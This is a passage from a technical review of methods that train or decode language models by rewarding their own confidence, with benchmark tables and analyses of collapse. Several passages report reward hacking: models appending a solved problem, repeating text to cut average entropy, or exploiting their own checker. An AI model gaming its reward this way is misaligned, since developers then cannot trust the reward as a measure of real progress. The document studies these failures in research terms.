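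| Training | Correct answers used as the training signal | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24.9% | 22.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Yes | 25.7% | 18.3% |
| GRPO | Yes | 42.1% | 25.4% |
| RLOO | Yes | 43.9% | 27.5% |
| EM-FT | No | 40.2% | 22.8% |
| EM-RL-sequence | No | 41.6% | 26.4% |
| EM-RL-token | No | 42.9% | 27.0% |

The entropy methods scored close to the algorithms that used correct answers, and in mathematics EM-FT did so with about a thirteenth of the computation. The differences among the leading methods are too small to rank them. On the 83 problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), EM-RL-token solved 48 and GRPO solved 47. On 90 AIME problems, EM-RL-token solved 17 and GRPO solved 19. EM-FT solved 13 of the AIME problems, one fewer than the untrained model, so its gains came from easier problems.

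Agarwal and colleagues decided when to stop each entropy-minimisation run by checking accuracy on a validation set, so the runs still used correct answers. The stopping point matters because models trained to be more certain often get worse if training continues.

The gains nearly vanished with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which averaged 19.6% on the same mathematics benchmarks before training. The three entropy methods brought it to between 19.9% and 20.5%, while RLOO reached 25.6%. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, all three entropy methods cut its score from 22.4% to about 19%. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that Llama initially lacks some of the reasoning habits that Qwen models have, which would make its confidence a poor guide to correctness. RLOO's result shows that Llama could still learn from the same problems when the reward depended on correct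 answers.

Entropy training also failed to help on a task about individual people's values. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct read 52 statements reflecting one person's answers to the World Values Survey and had to choose which further statement that person would agree with. It scored 65.9% before training and between 66.0% and 66.3% afterwards. The training can make a model more certain about what people in general believe without teaching it anything about a particular person.

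### Lowering entropy while the model writes

EM-INF, the decoding method, leaves the parameters alone. Before each token, the model produces a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the logits into probabilities. EM-INF treats the logits as adjustable numbers and takes 5 to 15 small steps to reduce

max(H, δ)

where H is the entropy of the resulting distribution and δ is a floor, usually between 0.1 and 0.5. Once the entropy reaches the floor, further steps change nothing. The decoder then samples a token from the adjusted distribution. Without the floor, the procedure would approach greedy decoding.

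Lowering the temperature multiplies every logit by the same factor, so the tokens keep their order. An EM-INF step instead changes the logit of a token with probability p by an amount proportional to

p × (log p + H)

The change is positive for likely tokens and negative for unlikely ones. Because it is scaled by p, extremely unlikely tokens barely move, while moderately unlikely ones can drop considerably and fall below tokens they previously outranked. Agarwal and colleagues prove that such swaps can happen when the model is very uncertain, but that the most likely token always stays the most likely.

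This guarantee is a drawback when the top token leads into a loop, as it did for the student model described earlier. If EM-INF ran until it reached the floor, it would raise the cyclic step's probability from 0.3 to about 0.9 or more.

Agarwal and colleagues compared EM-INF with several other decoding methods. Adaptive temperature lowers the temperature at each token until entropy falls to a target. Self-consistency takes the most common answer among four samples. Iterative refinement gives the model its previous solution and asks for a better one, so it resembles a self-critique pass. The table gives average accuracy on the five mathematics benchmarks.

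| Decoding method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling at temperature 0.1 | 44.2% | 40.5% | 19.6% |
| Greedy decoding | 45.1% | 40.8% | 19.6% |
| Iterative refinement | 44.2% | 40.1% | 19.9% |
| Self-consistency | 45.4% | 40.3% | 21.1% |
| Adaptive temperature | 45.3% | 43.3% | 23.1% |
| EM-INF | 46.4% | 42.0% | 21.7% |

EM-INF beat iterative refinement with all three models and needed only one pass instead of three. Refinement barely changed the scores, and with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct it scored the same as ordinary sampling on all five benchmarks. Adaptive temperature, which cannot reorder tokens, did better than EM-INF with two of the three models, so reordering is probably not the main source of the gains.

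Low entropy alone cannot explain the gains either, because greedy decoding has zero entropy and still scored below EM-INF with every model. Either some remaining randomness helps, as it does when models escape loops, or the differences are partly noise.

Combining EM-INF with self-consistency or iterative refinement helped, but the benefit shrank with more samples or rounds. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to reduced diversity. Self-consistency and iterative refinement both depend on the model giving different outputs across attempts, which EM-INF makes less likely.

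### Four more problems on SciCode

The most striking claim for EM-INF is that it let an open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, outperform GPT-4o on SciCode, a benchmark of research-level scientific programming. The model's score on main problems rose from 4.6% to 10.7%. According to *SciCode* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, the test set has 65 main problems, divided into 288 subproblems. The gain is therefore from three main problems to seven. Converting the other scores in the same way gives:

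| Decoding method | Main problems solved, of 65 | Subproblems solved, of 288 |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 3 | 73 |
| Greedy decoding | 3 | 73 |
| Iterative refinement | 5 | 71 |
| Adaptive temperature | 5 | 83 |
| EM-INF | 7 | 78 |

EM-INF's four extra problems are weak evidence that it improves on unmodified decoding. Even if it also solved all three problems that unmodified decoding solved, two equally good methods would differ this way on the other four, with one method solving all of them and the other none, one time in eight. The claim that EM-INF beat GPT-4o depends on a single main problem, as it solved seven and GPT-4o solved six. GPT-4o solved 102 subproblems to EM-INF's 78, and adaptive temperature also solved more subproblems than EM-INF. Iterative refinement solved two more main problems than unmodified decoding but two fewer subproblems, so the benchmark shows little difference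 between them.

The benchmark is also unreliable. *SciCode-Verified* (Hu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) audited all 65 test problems and found 192 defects that could make the grader reject a correct solution. These defects affected 58 of the 64 repairable problems, and the one unrepairable problem had no reproducible answer. In many cases the reference solution followed a convention that the instructions never specified, such as the sign of a matrix column. A main problem counts as solved only if every subproblem passes, so one such defect can decide the result. After the repairs, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on main problems rose from 23.4% to 92.2%. A gain of four problems on the original test could partly reflect matching unstated conventions.

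### RENT and the confidence of late tokens

In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) use a method called RENT to reward a model for being certain about the tokens it generates. The reward is the negative of the average token entropy. They found that confidence in the last part of a response correlated much more strongly with accuracy than confidence in the first part.

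Confidence in the tokens of the final answer was only weakly related to accuracy. This is likely because the model has usually produced the result by then and is copying it from the line above, so its confidence is very high whether the result is right or wrong. Any control that prompts a model for its answer and then measures its confidence in the digits may have the same problem.

RENT improved accuracy for most of the combinations of model and benchmark that Prabhudesai and colleagues tried. They trained on the test questions themselves, without the answers, except on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems with a separate training set. They also ran a valuable control, in which the reward depended only on whether the model put its answer in the required format:

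| Model and benchmark | Before training | Format reward | RENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, AMC | 49.5% | 56.0% | 59.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, GPQA | 22.5% | 34.0% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH500 | 76.2% | 77.4% | 82.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME 2024 | 11.0% | 15.6% | 27.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AMC | 22.1% | 26.5% | 33.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GSM8K | 85.7% | 86.6% | 85.9% |

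GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, and MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems. Formatting accounts for about two-thirds of the gain in the first two rows but less than a third on AIME. The Llama result on AMC makes the failure that Agarwal and colleagues reported with the same model harder to interpret, although the model trained with RENT had the advantage of being tested on its training questions.

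Over five benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 50.2% before training, 52.8% after training with rewards assigned by coin flip, 55.9% with rewards for the most common answer, and 57.7% with RENT. RENT's lead over rewarding the most common answer came entirely from the 30 AIME problems. The scores with random rewards almost exactly match those with the format reward, which suggests that both mostly taught the model to present its answers properly.

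### Intuitor and self-certainty

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, replaced entropy with self-certainty, a score for how far the next-token distribution is from uniform. For a vocabulary of V tokens, it is

−(log(V × p₁) + log(V × p₂) + … + log(V × p_V)) / V

averaged over the positions in the response. Entropy weights each token by its probability, so unlikely tokens barely affect it. Self-certainty weights them all equally, so it mainly measures how firmly the model has ruled out the alternatives. For three tokens, the distributions (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.29, 0.01) have almost the same entropy, 0.92 and 0.94 bits. Their self-certainty is 0.74 and 1.40 bits, because the second distribution all but excludes one option.

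The resulting method, Intuitor, uses GRPO with self-certainty as the only reward. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with it on 7,500 mathematics problems and compared the result with the same model rewarded for correct final answers. Intuitor raised the MATH500 score from 54.4% to 61.2%, while the correct-answer reward raised it to 63.6%. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, Intuitor raised the score from 9.3% to 15.3%, but the correct-answer reward lowered it to 8.5%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to Intuitor's reward covering the whole response instead of only the final answer.

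Of the models compared on MATH500, the one trained with Intuitor also showed the clearest gap in self-certainty between its right and wrong answers. This is encouraging because a model could instead raise its confidence equally in both.

Intuitor also worked on models outside the Qwen family. In mathematics, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose from 43.6% to 47.6%. OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model with public training data, rose from 30.2% to 37.2%, compared with 37.4% when trained on correct answers. But Intuitor failed with the base version of Llama-3.2-3B, which had not learned to follow the chat format and stayed near zero.

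### EMPO and agreement in meaning

Zhang and colleagues' EMPO method makes the model more certain of its final answer, regardless of the reasoning that led to it. The model answers each question several times, and a program groups the answers by meaning. Each response receives a reward equal to its group's share of the samples. If seven responses split into groups of four, two and one, the rewards are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. After GRPO's rescaling, the responses in the group of four score +0.84, those in the group of two −0.84 and the lone response −1.67. Training therefore moves probability towards the most common answer, which lowers semantic entropy.

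A model could exploit this reward by giving the same wrong answer every time. EMPO tries to reduce this risk by training only on questions whose semantic entropy lies between two thresholds. Above the upper threshold, the answers are too scattered for the most common one to be reliable. Below the lower threshold, the answers already largely agree, and further training would mainly make the model overconfident. The thresholds cannot exclude a question that the model answers wrongly in, say, 55% of samples, because the entropy of those samples is moderate.

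EMPO raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average on five mathematics benchmarks from 30.7% to 48.1%, compared with 46.8% for GRPO with correct answers. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across many subjects, EMPO raised Qwen2.5-7B from 32.1% to 50.1%, but GRPO reached 54.5%. Adding five worked examples to the prompt raised the original model to 46.8%, so most of EMPO's 18-point gain was available without further training.

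Zhang and colleagues also measured how often at least one of k attempts is right. EMPO and GRPO both improved this figure when k was small. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the model without this training caught up and sometimes overtook them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training makes the model better at selecting reasoning it could already produce. This helps someone who wants one answer, but it enables the model to solve few new problems.

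### One-shot entropy minimisation

If training mostly selects abilities the model already has, it may need very little data. In *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a single problem for ten steps. Like EM-FT, their method minimises token entropy directly, but it uses the average rather than the total. The model's average score on six benchmarks in mathematics, logic and programming rose from 29.2% to 51.1%. A model that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning on 129,000 problems also scored 51.1%.

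Choosing the training problem requires correct answers, although the training step itself does not. Gao and colleagues sampled several solutions to each candidate problem, marked them right or wrong, and selected the problem with the highest variance in correctness. If the model is right with probability p, that variance is p(1 − p), which is largest when the model succeeds half the time. One problem that met the criterion was to find the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail. Its listed answer is 12.8 miles per hour, but the correct value is about 12.7, so the marking was not entirely reliable.

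Changing only the random seed could also change the average mathematics score by a factor of two. Gao and colleagues trained 13,440 models to study such effects. They chose a training temperature of 0.5 for their main results partly because its greater variance produced higher peaks, so the headline score probably represents a good run more than a typical one. Performance peaked at about step 10 and then declined, even though entropy continued to fall.

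As in the experiments by Agarwal and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B gained almost nothing in mathematics, rising from 23.6% to 24.3%. A Qwen model that had already been trained with reinforcement learning fell from 44.1% to 39.1%. The order of training seems to matter. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning after entropy minimisation improved results, and the reverse order worsened them. Zhao and colleagues similarly got 67.2% on MATH500 from one round of Intuitor followed by one of GRPO, compared with 64.4% from two rounds of GRPO.

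Qwen's strong response may reflect contamination. If a model saw benchmark problems during pretraining, sharpening could make it recite remembered answers more reliably. A 2026 version of the work, *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning*, tests this on a 7-billion-parameter model pretrained from scratch on strictly decontaminated data. One unlabelled example and about ten steps still produced substantial gains in mathematics, logic and programming. Memorised test problems therefore cannot fully explain the gains, and the OLMo-2 result with Intuitor supports the same conclusion. The 2026 version describes entropy minimisation more as reshaping the model's distribution than as learning in the usual sense.

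Differences in prompting also make the gains hard to compare across studies. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 43.8% on MATH problems in the experiments by Agarwal and colleagues, 53.0% in those by Gao and colleagues and 64.8% in those by Zhang and colleagues. After training, the scores were much closer, at 70.8%, 78.8% and 78.0%. Zhang and colleagues noticed that a system prompt could improve the untrained model's score, so the size of the reported gain depends heavily on how well the experimenters prompted the untrained model.

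### Choosing the most certain step

*Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation* (Legrand, Kardos and colleagues, 2026) applies self-certainty one reasoning step at a time, without training. The model writes several candidates for the next step, each usually ending at a blank line. The system adds the candidate with the highest average self-certainty to the solution and repeats until the model gives an answer or reaches 40 steps. Unlike EM-INF, this method can choose a step that starts with an unlikely token, provided the rest of the step has high self-certainty.

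The experiments used small Qwen and Llama models (0.5 to 3 billion parameters) on MATH500 and 100 GSM8K problems. Choosing among two, four or eight candidates generally improved on greedy decoding and often matched or beat a majority vote with a similar token budget. It also helped on Danish translations of the GSM8K problems, where one model's accuracy rose as much as fourfold from a low starting point.

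On 100 MATH500 problems, Qwen2.5-3B was most accurate when the system chose the most certain of 16 candidates for only the first few steps, and less accurate when it did so at every step. Legrand and colleagues suggest that early steps settle the plan, and that selecting for confidence throughout leads to brittle or degenerate reasoning.

### Measurements of length, repetition and stopping

Few of these experiments measured runaway reasoning. Agarwal and colleagues observed in a case study that EM-INF produced code in a more concise style, with fewer comments. Zhang and colleagues noted that EMPO's gains came without a consistent increase in response length. Prabhudesai and colleagues focused on accuracy and confidence, as did Gao and colleagues.

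Legrand and colleagues recorded token use and the number of reasoning steps. In ordinary decoding, solutions that ended after 5 to 10 steps were more likely to be right, while wrong ones often ran until they reached the limit. Self-certainty fell steadily in these long wrong solutions, whereas a model in a loop becomes almost completely certain. A rule that stops generation when certainty is high would therefore miss the long wrong solutions.

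Zhao and colleagues provide the most evidence on response length, and it is mixed. Qwen2.5-1.5B initially produced a lot of repetitive nonsense, and Intuitor shortened its responses by removing much of it. With Qwen2.5-3B and larger models, Intuitor generally produced longer responses than GRPO did. Even before training, Qwen2.5-7B tended to solve the given problem and then start on an unrelated one, and this runaway output got worse over the course of the first training attempt. A simpler prompt, a lower learning rate and more samples per problem fixed this.

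In another run, Zhao and colleagues scored responses with a fixed copy of the original model instead of the model in training. After about 100 steps, the model learned to add a second, already solved problem to its answer. This raised the average self-certainty of the response, but responses became much longer and accuracy collapsed.

They also tested other certainty rewards. When the reward was the log-probability of the whole response, as in EM-RL-sequence, Qwen2.5-3B's responses quickly became shorter and its accuracy fell. When they divided that reward by length, Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote longer responses, which raised its reward. Rewarding low average token entropy made the same model more repetitive until it produced a single character over and over, whatever the prompt.

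That last reward has the same form as RENT's, but Prabhudesai and colleagues saw no such collapse. All their models had already learned to follow instructions, whereas Qwen2.5-1.5B was a base model that often repeated itself before this training began. The collapse result applies less directly to EM-RL-token, which sums entropy over the response and so penalises a long repetitive answer unless the model assigns nearly all probability to each token it generates.

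## Why training on certainty helps at first and then fails

Training a model to be more certain often improves its accuracy for a while and then undoes the gain, as it did in the runs by Gao and colleagues. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) argues that every reward based only on a model's own outputs sharpens the model's initial distribution. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) Whether this sharpening helps depends on whether the model's most likely answers were right to begin with.

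### The sharpening theorem

The proof covers majority-vote rewards. The model answers a question several times, and each response earns 1 if it ends in the most common answer and 0 otherwise. Training then maximises the average reward minus β times a penalty for moving away from the current model. The best new distribution under this objective multiplies the probability of every response with the most common answer by e^(1/β), then rescales everything to sum to 1. If the most common answer had probability p, its new probability is

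p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

This is easier to follow in odds, p / (1 − p), because each round multiplies the odds by e^(1/β). Suppose that factor is 3 and the most common answer starts with 60% of the probability. Its odds rise from 1.5 to 4.5, 13.5 and 40.5 over three rounds. The table shows how accuracy changes when that answer is right, and when it is wrong and the right answer starts at 30%.

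| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the most common answer | 60% | 82% | 93% | 98% |
| Accuracy if that answer is right | 60% | 82% | 93% | 98% |
| Accuracy if that answer is wrong | 30% | 14% | 5% | 2% |

The average reward rises in exactly the same way in both cases.

The theorem is that the most common answer's probability converges to 1 if that answer stays the most common throughout training and every update raises its probability. The proof also requires each update to cover at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the best new distribution, because otherwise the increases could shrink so fast that the probability stalled below 1. Responses that reach that answer keep their relative probabilities, so the model can still reason in different ways but always reaches the same answer.

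He and colleagues checked the assumptions on four mathematics problems, sampling 1,024 responses at each step. The most common answer never changed, and after 50 steps it accounted for at least 98.5% of responses to each problem. It did not need a majority at the start, and on one problem it rose from 6.6% of responses to 99%. Ordinary training samples far fewer responses, often eight, so when two answers are nearly tied the vote can switch between them. The assumption that the most common answer will stay the same is safest when one answer has a clear lead.

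The researchers give a proof sketch, not a full theorem, for rewards based on entropy or probability. These rewards favour responses to which the model already assigns high probability, and raising that probability preserves their advantage. The sketch does not apply to self-certainty, because an unlikely response can have high self-certainty.

### The rise and fall in experiments

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on AIME and AMC problems. At first, majority-vote training matched or beat training on correct answers. Then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising.

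The researchers tried five rewards and varied the temperature, the number of responses per problem, the size of each update batch and the strength of the penalty. Nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. When they combined the most stable settings for majority voting, the model still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, after about four passes through the problems. Sampling more responses makes a vote more reliable, but it also made the model collapse sooner. Runs with 32 responses per problem collapsed within 180 steps and runs with 16 within 220, while runs with eight or fewer lasted a full pass.

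A penalty with β set to 0.005 delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. One possible reason is that e^(1/β) in the formula is then e^200, so the penalty lets the odds grow almost without limit.

The theorem cannot explain the collapse by itself. If the most common answer to each question never changed, accuracy would settle at the share of questions where the original vote was right, but in practice it can fall to zero. In one test, the researchers collected votes on 1,024 problems once and trained on those fixed votes for 1,024 updates. The model came to agree with the votes completely, but its accuracy was zero on all three contests. The theorem treats each question separately, whereas a real model uses the same parameters for all of them, so an update for one question can change the answer to another.

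The model's earlier training also matters. Under majority-vote training, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, while a 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did not collapse during the run. Across seven models, those that lasted longer also tended to gain more from training on correct answers. He et al. therefore propose using the step at which a model collapses as a low-compute way to choose which model to train. They say the test needs no correct answers, but it does, because they define collapse by comparing the rewards with those based on correct answers.

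The researchers trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, using an entropy reward. In 22 cases, the model's greedy answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model became more confident in it. Two answers went from wrong to right, and one went from right to wrong. The greedy answer can change because the response with the highest reward sometimes gives a different answer. In the two cases that improved, the highest-reward response was usually right even though the greedy answer started out wrong.

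### Repetition and very short answers

The five rewards led to different kinds of failure. Majority voting and self-certainty degraded slowly. Rewarding the probability of the whole response made answers too short, because that probability is the product of the token probabilities and each extra token lowers it. If each token has a probability of 0.99, a 200-token response has a probability of 0.13 and a 100-token response 0.37. Halving the length nearly triples the reward, so training favours shorter answers.

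Rewards based on average entropy had the opposite effect. Suppose a 200-token solution has an average entropy of 0.3 bits per token. If the model adds 800 tokens of repetition at 0.01 bits each, the average falls to 0.07 bits, and the reward improves although the solution is no better. He et al. found this repetition with both of their entropy rewards, and Zhao et al. found it with one of theirs. Rewards based on sums, which Agarwal et al. used, do not have this flaw.

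### Gains from training on wrong answers

Sharpening can improve a model even when most of the answers it reinforces are wrong. He and colleagues picked six problems on which the highest-reward response was mostly wrong and trained a separate copy of the model on each. After this training, the greedy answer changed from wrong to right on two other problems. However, both had already improved when the model trained on them directly, so the test used problems known to respond well to sharpening.

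A larger test used 32 problems, chosen so that the model's most common answer was wrong on almost all of them. After 100 training steps, the most common answer was wrong on every problem, yet accuracy on AIME and AMC had risen. The model could not have learned correct solutions from those answers, but it may have learned something more general, such as how to finish an answer in the expected format.

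Small training sets also prevented collapse. The researchers trained models on 32 to 16,384 problems for 600 steps. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while runs with 512 or more collapsed and rewarded wrong answers. The researchers suggest that a small set changes the model only locally. After 600 steps, the model trained on 512 problems had moved about twice as far from its starting distribution as the one trained on 32.

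This makes certainty training more suitable for adapting a model to a small set of questions just before it answers them. He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, using majority votes in place of correct answers, and its average accuracy reached 68.1%. If training only sharpened the model's answers to each question separately, the ceiling would be roughly 50.8%, the score of a majority vote over 1,024 responses from the untrained model. The extra five problems most plausibly come from updates on one problem helping with another, so this effect can improve a model in short training even though it ruins one in long training.

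Another experiment used the model's judgement of its own answers as the reward. The task was the Countdown game, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Solutions are hard to find but take only simple arithmetic to check, which makes the game a favourable case for this method. The model wrote a solution and then, in response to a separate prompt, judged whether it was correct. Accuracy rose further than with an entropy reward. Around step 200 the model began to exploit its own checker and the rewards became less accurate, but they then recovered while the share of correct solutions kept rising. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B learned with only one of two checking prompts, while the version trained to follow instructions learned with both.

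### Better formatting, then fewer right answers

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, found that accuracy peaked even earlier. They trained several Qwen models on 7,500 mathematics problems, using self-certainty or one of two average-entropy measures as the reward. Accuracy generally improved for about 20 steps, or roughly a third of a pass through the problems, and then declined. The table gives accuracy on MATH500.

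| Model and reward | Step 0 | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 60 | Step 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, self-certainty | 52.4% | 58.3% | 52.6% | 49.6% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, self-certainty | 58.7% | 62.1% | 57.1% | 56.3% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, token entropy | 58.7% | 72.0% | 74.8% | 72.2% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, token entropy | 59.1% | 72.2% | 72.3% | 79.8% | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, self-certainty | 53.2% | 63.0% | 64.6% | 65.6% | 67.0% |
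| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, self-certainty | 63.6% | 62.1% | 59.1% | 53.4% | 49.6% |

Some runs did not follow this pattern. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extensive mathematical training, kept improving, and two of the token-entropy runs stayed well above their starting scores. The instruction-tuned model got worse from the start.

The researchers assessed Qwen2.5-3B's answers separately for correctness and format. Between steps 0 and 20, correct answers in the required format rose from 260 to 288, but correct answers in any format fell from 291 to 289. Better formatting therefore accounts for the whole gain. By step 40, the model had only 261 correct answers in any format. (The study's text gives 235, but its breakdown shows that this is the number of wrong answers.) The score was then almost back where it began, although the model was solving 30 fewer problems than at step 0.

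*No Free Lunch* also includes examples in which entropy training first stops runaway reasoning and then, when continued, causes errors. One problem asks for the remainder when a long polynomial is divided by x² − 1. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B found the correct remainder, −13x + 3, after about 2,800 tokens, then debated whether to write it as 3 − 13x until it reached its 3,072-token limit without giving a final answer. After 40 steps of token-entropy training, it solved the problem directly and stopped. After 80 steps, it correctly listed the x terms as 5 + 7 − 12 − 8 − 5, but added them up to −5 instead of −13 and gave the wrong answer without checking. Some of this model's gain from training probably came from finishing within the token limit.

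One proposed explanation for the decline is the loss of high-entropy transition words, such as "but", "wait" and "check". In Qwen3-1.7B's responses, the frequency of these words fell from 5.4% to 3.4% over 80 steps of self-certainty training. Losing a few may stop needless checking, but losing too many could leave errors uncorrected. However, the timing fits poorly in other models. In Qwen2.5-3B, the frequency fell from 0.7% to 0.4% by step 20, while accuracy was still rising. It then changed little as accuracy fell by 13 points. The loss of these words may therefore be more a symptom of the damage than its cause.

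The benefit also depended on the model's initial entropy. The researchers averaged a model's base and instruction-tuned parameters in different proportions. Mixtures with an initial entropy of 0.49 or more improved substantially, while those at 0.44 or below barely improved. This suggests certainty training helps models that are less certain than they should be. But He and colleagues found that base models, which began with higher entropy, often collapsed sooner than their fine-tuned versions. High initial entropy may make an early gain possible without making it last.

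### Standard training often tries to keep entropy up

Reinforcement learning on correct answers also lowers entropy, and researchers often treat this as a problem. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, studied eleven open models. In the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual gain in accuracy. The relationship closely followed

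R = −a × e^H + b

where R is accuracy, H is entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. When entropy reaches zero, accuracy reaches b − a and has no further to go. Lower entropy accompanies better performance here, but it also uses up the variety that lets the model discover better solutions.

Entropy falls when training mostly raises the probability of tokens that were already likely, and rises when it mostly favours unlikely ones. Cui and colleagues therefore limit the updates for the tokens that contribute most to the fall in entropy. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes their two methods. Clip-Cov ignores the updates for a few of these tokens, and KL-Cov penalises large changes to them. According to the *Recipe* page in the documentation for the verl training library, their methods beat GRPO by an average of 2.0% with a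 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% with a 32-billion-parameter one.

Other researchers have found causes of entropy collapse in the training algorithms. GRPO-style methods limit how far one update can change a token's probability. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows that the limit on increases in successful responses lowers entropy, while the limit on decreases in unsuccessful ones raises it. Developers can adjust these limits to slow the collapse. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) identifies numerical precision as another influence on entropy. Models trained with the paper's entropy-preserving methods performed better and remained easier to train on new tasks.

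High-entropy tokens, which rewards for certainty suppress most, seem especially valuable for learning. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) compares training on every token with training on only the 20% with the highest entropy. The restricted version performed as well or better, although it also produced longer responses.

High entropy is not a reliable goal either. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) reports that GTPO drove entropy almost to zero early in training, yet its 7-billion-parameter model still scored 71.0% on MATH500. At the same model size, the score for Clip-Cov, a method designed to preserve entropy, fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000. Its responses grew until they hit the token limit, and the share containing a properly marked answer dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) treats entropy collapse followed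 by an explosion of entropy as a recognised failure pattern in small training runs.

Rewarding correct answers does not prevent repetition either. *IIB-LPO* (2026) finds that, under standard GRPO, accuracy levelled off early while responses kept getting longer and more repetitive.

### Selective use of the model's confidence

Some researchers have tried to keep the model's confidence as the reward while making it harder to exploit. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) first reports how the simpler approach, Intuitor, can fail. When Qwen3-1.7B was trained with it, the model's average self-certainty rose from 55.0 at step 30 to 61.5 at step 80, while its validation accuracy fell from 73.4% to zero. The accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct also fell to zero, although that model had improved in Zhao and colleagues' shorter experiments.

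In one response, an Intuitor-trained model worked out that 284 / 2 = 142, then repeatedly listed and verified the divisors of 284 without including 142. Its self-certainty was higher than it had been at the best point in training.

Lu and colleagues argue that when self-certainty is averaged over a whole response, very certain tokens can mask uncertain ones. Their method, selective internal feedback (SIF), ranks the tokens in each response from most to least certain and averages their certainty in ten windows along that ranking. Among responses to the same question, one beats another if it is more certain in at least eight of the ten windows, and it earns a reward of 1 if it beats at least three-quarters of the others. SIF excludes responses that are too short from training, which removes one easy way to gain reward.

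The table gives average accuracy on 12 mathematics and science benchmarks. The Intuitor results are from the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy, and the SIF results are from the final checkpoint.

| Model | Untrained | Intuitor, best | SIF, final | GRPO with correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7% | 24.9% | 26.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0% | 34.5% | 39.2% | 36.1% |
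| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2% | 43.5% | 45.3% | 43.8% |

With SIF, a developer does not need correct answers to find the best stopping point. Training on fewer responses does not have the same effect on its own. When the researchers randomly discarded 10%, 20% or 40% of responses, Intuitor's final accuracy was still only 0%, 3% and 15%, respectively.

SIF reduced the late decline in accuracy but did not eliminate it. Between the middle and end of training, accuracy on the training batches fell by 4 points with SIF and by 44 with Intuitor. The experiments used only small models, and the runs that adapted a model to test questions lasted 80 steps. Majority voting under its most stable settings took about 1,000 steps to collapse, so these results don't show whether SIF would avoid collapse in longer training.

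### Breaking the self-confirming loop

*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the errors in the rewards. The loop is a feedback loop in training, in which a model rewards its own confident mistakes and becomes more confident in them. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer in 10 of 16 responses, the right answer in 4 and other wrong answers in 2. A majority vote rewards those 10 wrong responses and denies a reward to the 4 right ones, so 14 of the 16 rewards are incorrect. The more often the model gives that wrong answer, the more wrong responses earn a reward.

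The researchers added different kinds of errors to correct rewards for arithmetic problems to separate their effects. With the total error held constant, rewarding wrong answers did more damage than failing to reward right ones. Majority-vote training drifts toward rewarding wrong answers.

Their remedy trains two models together and pools their answers, so neither model's confidence alone determines the reward. When the pooled answers agree strongly, the reward is close to an ordinary majority vote. When they disagree, each answer gets partial credit according to how common it is, and training uses fewer responses with the most common answer. After training, the researchers merge the two models into one. They report average accuracy across six mathematics benchmarks and how often at least one of eight attempts is right.

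| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average accuracy | At least one of eight right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| Language model as judge | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| Intuitor | 33.7% | 48.3% |
| Two-model method | 37.5% | 52.8% |
| Correct answers | 38.9% | 55.5% |

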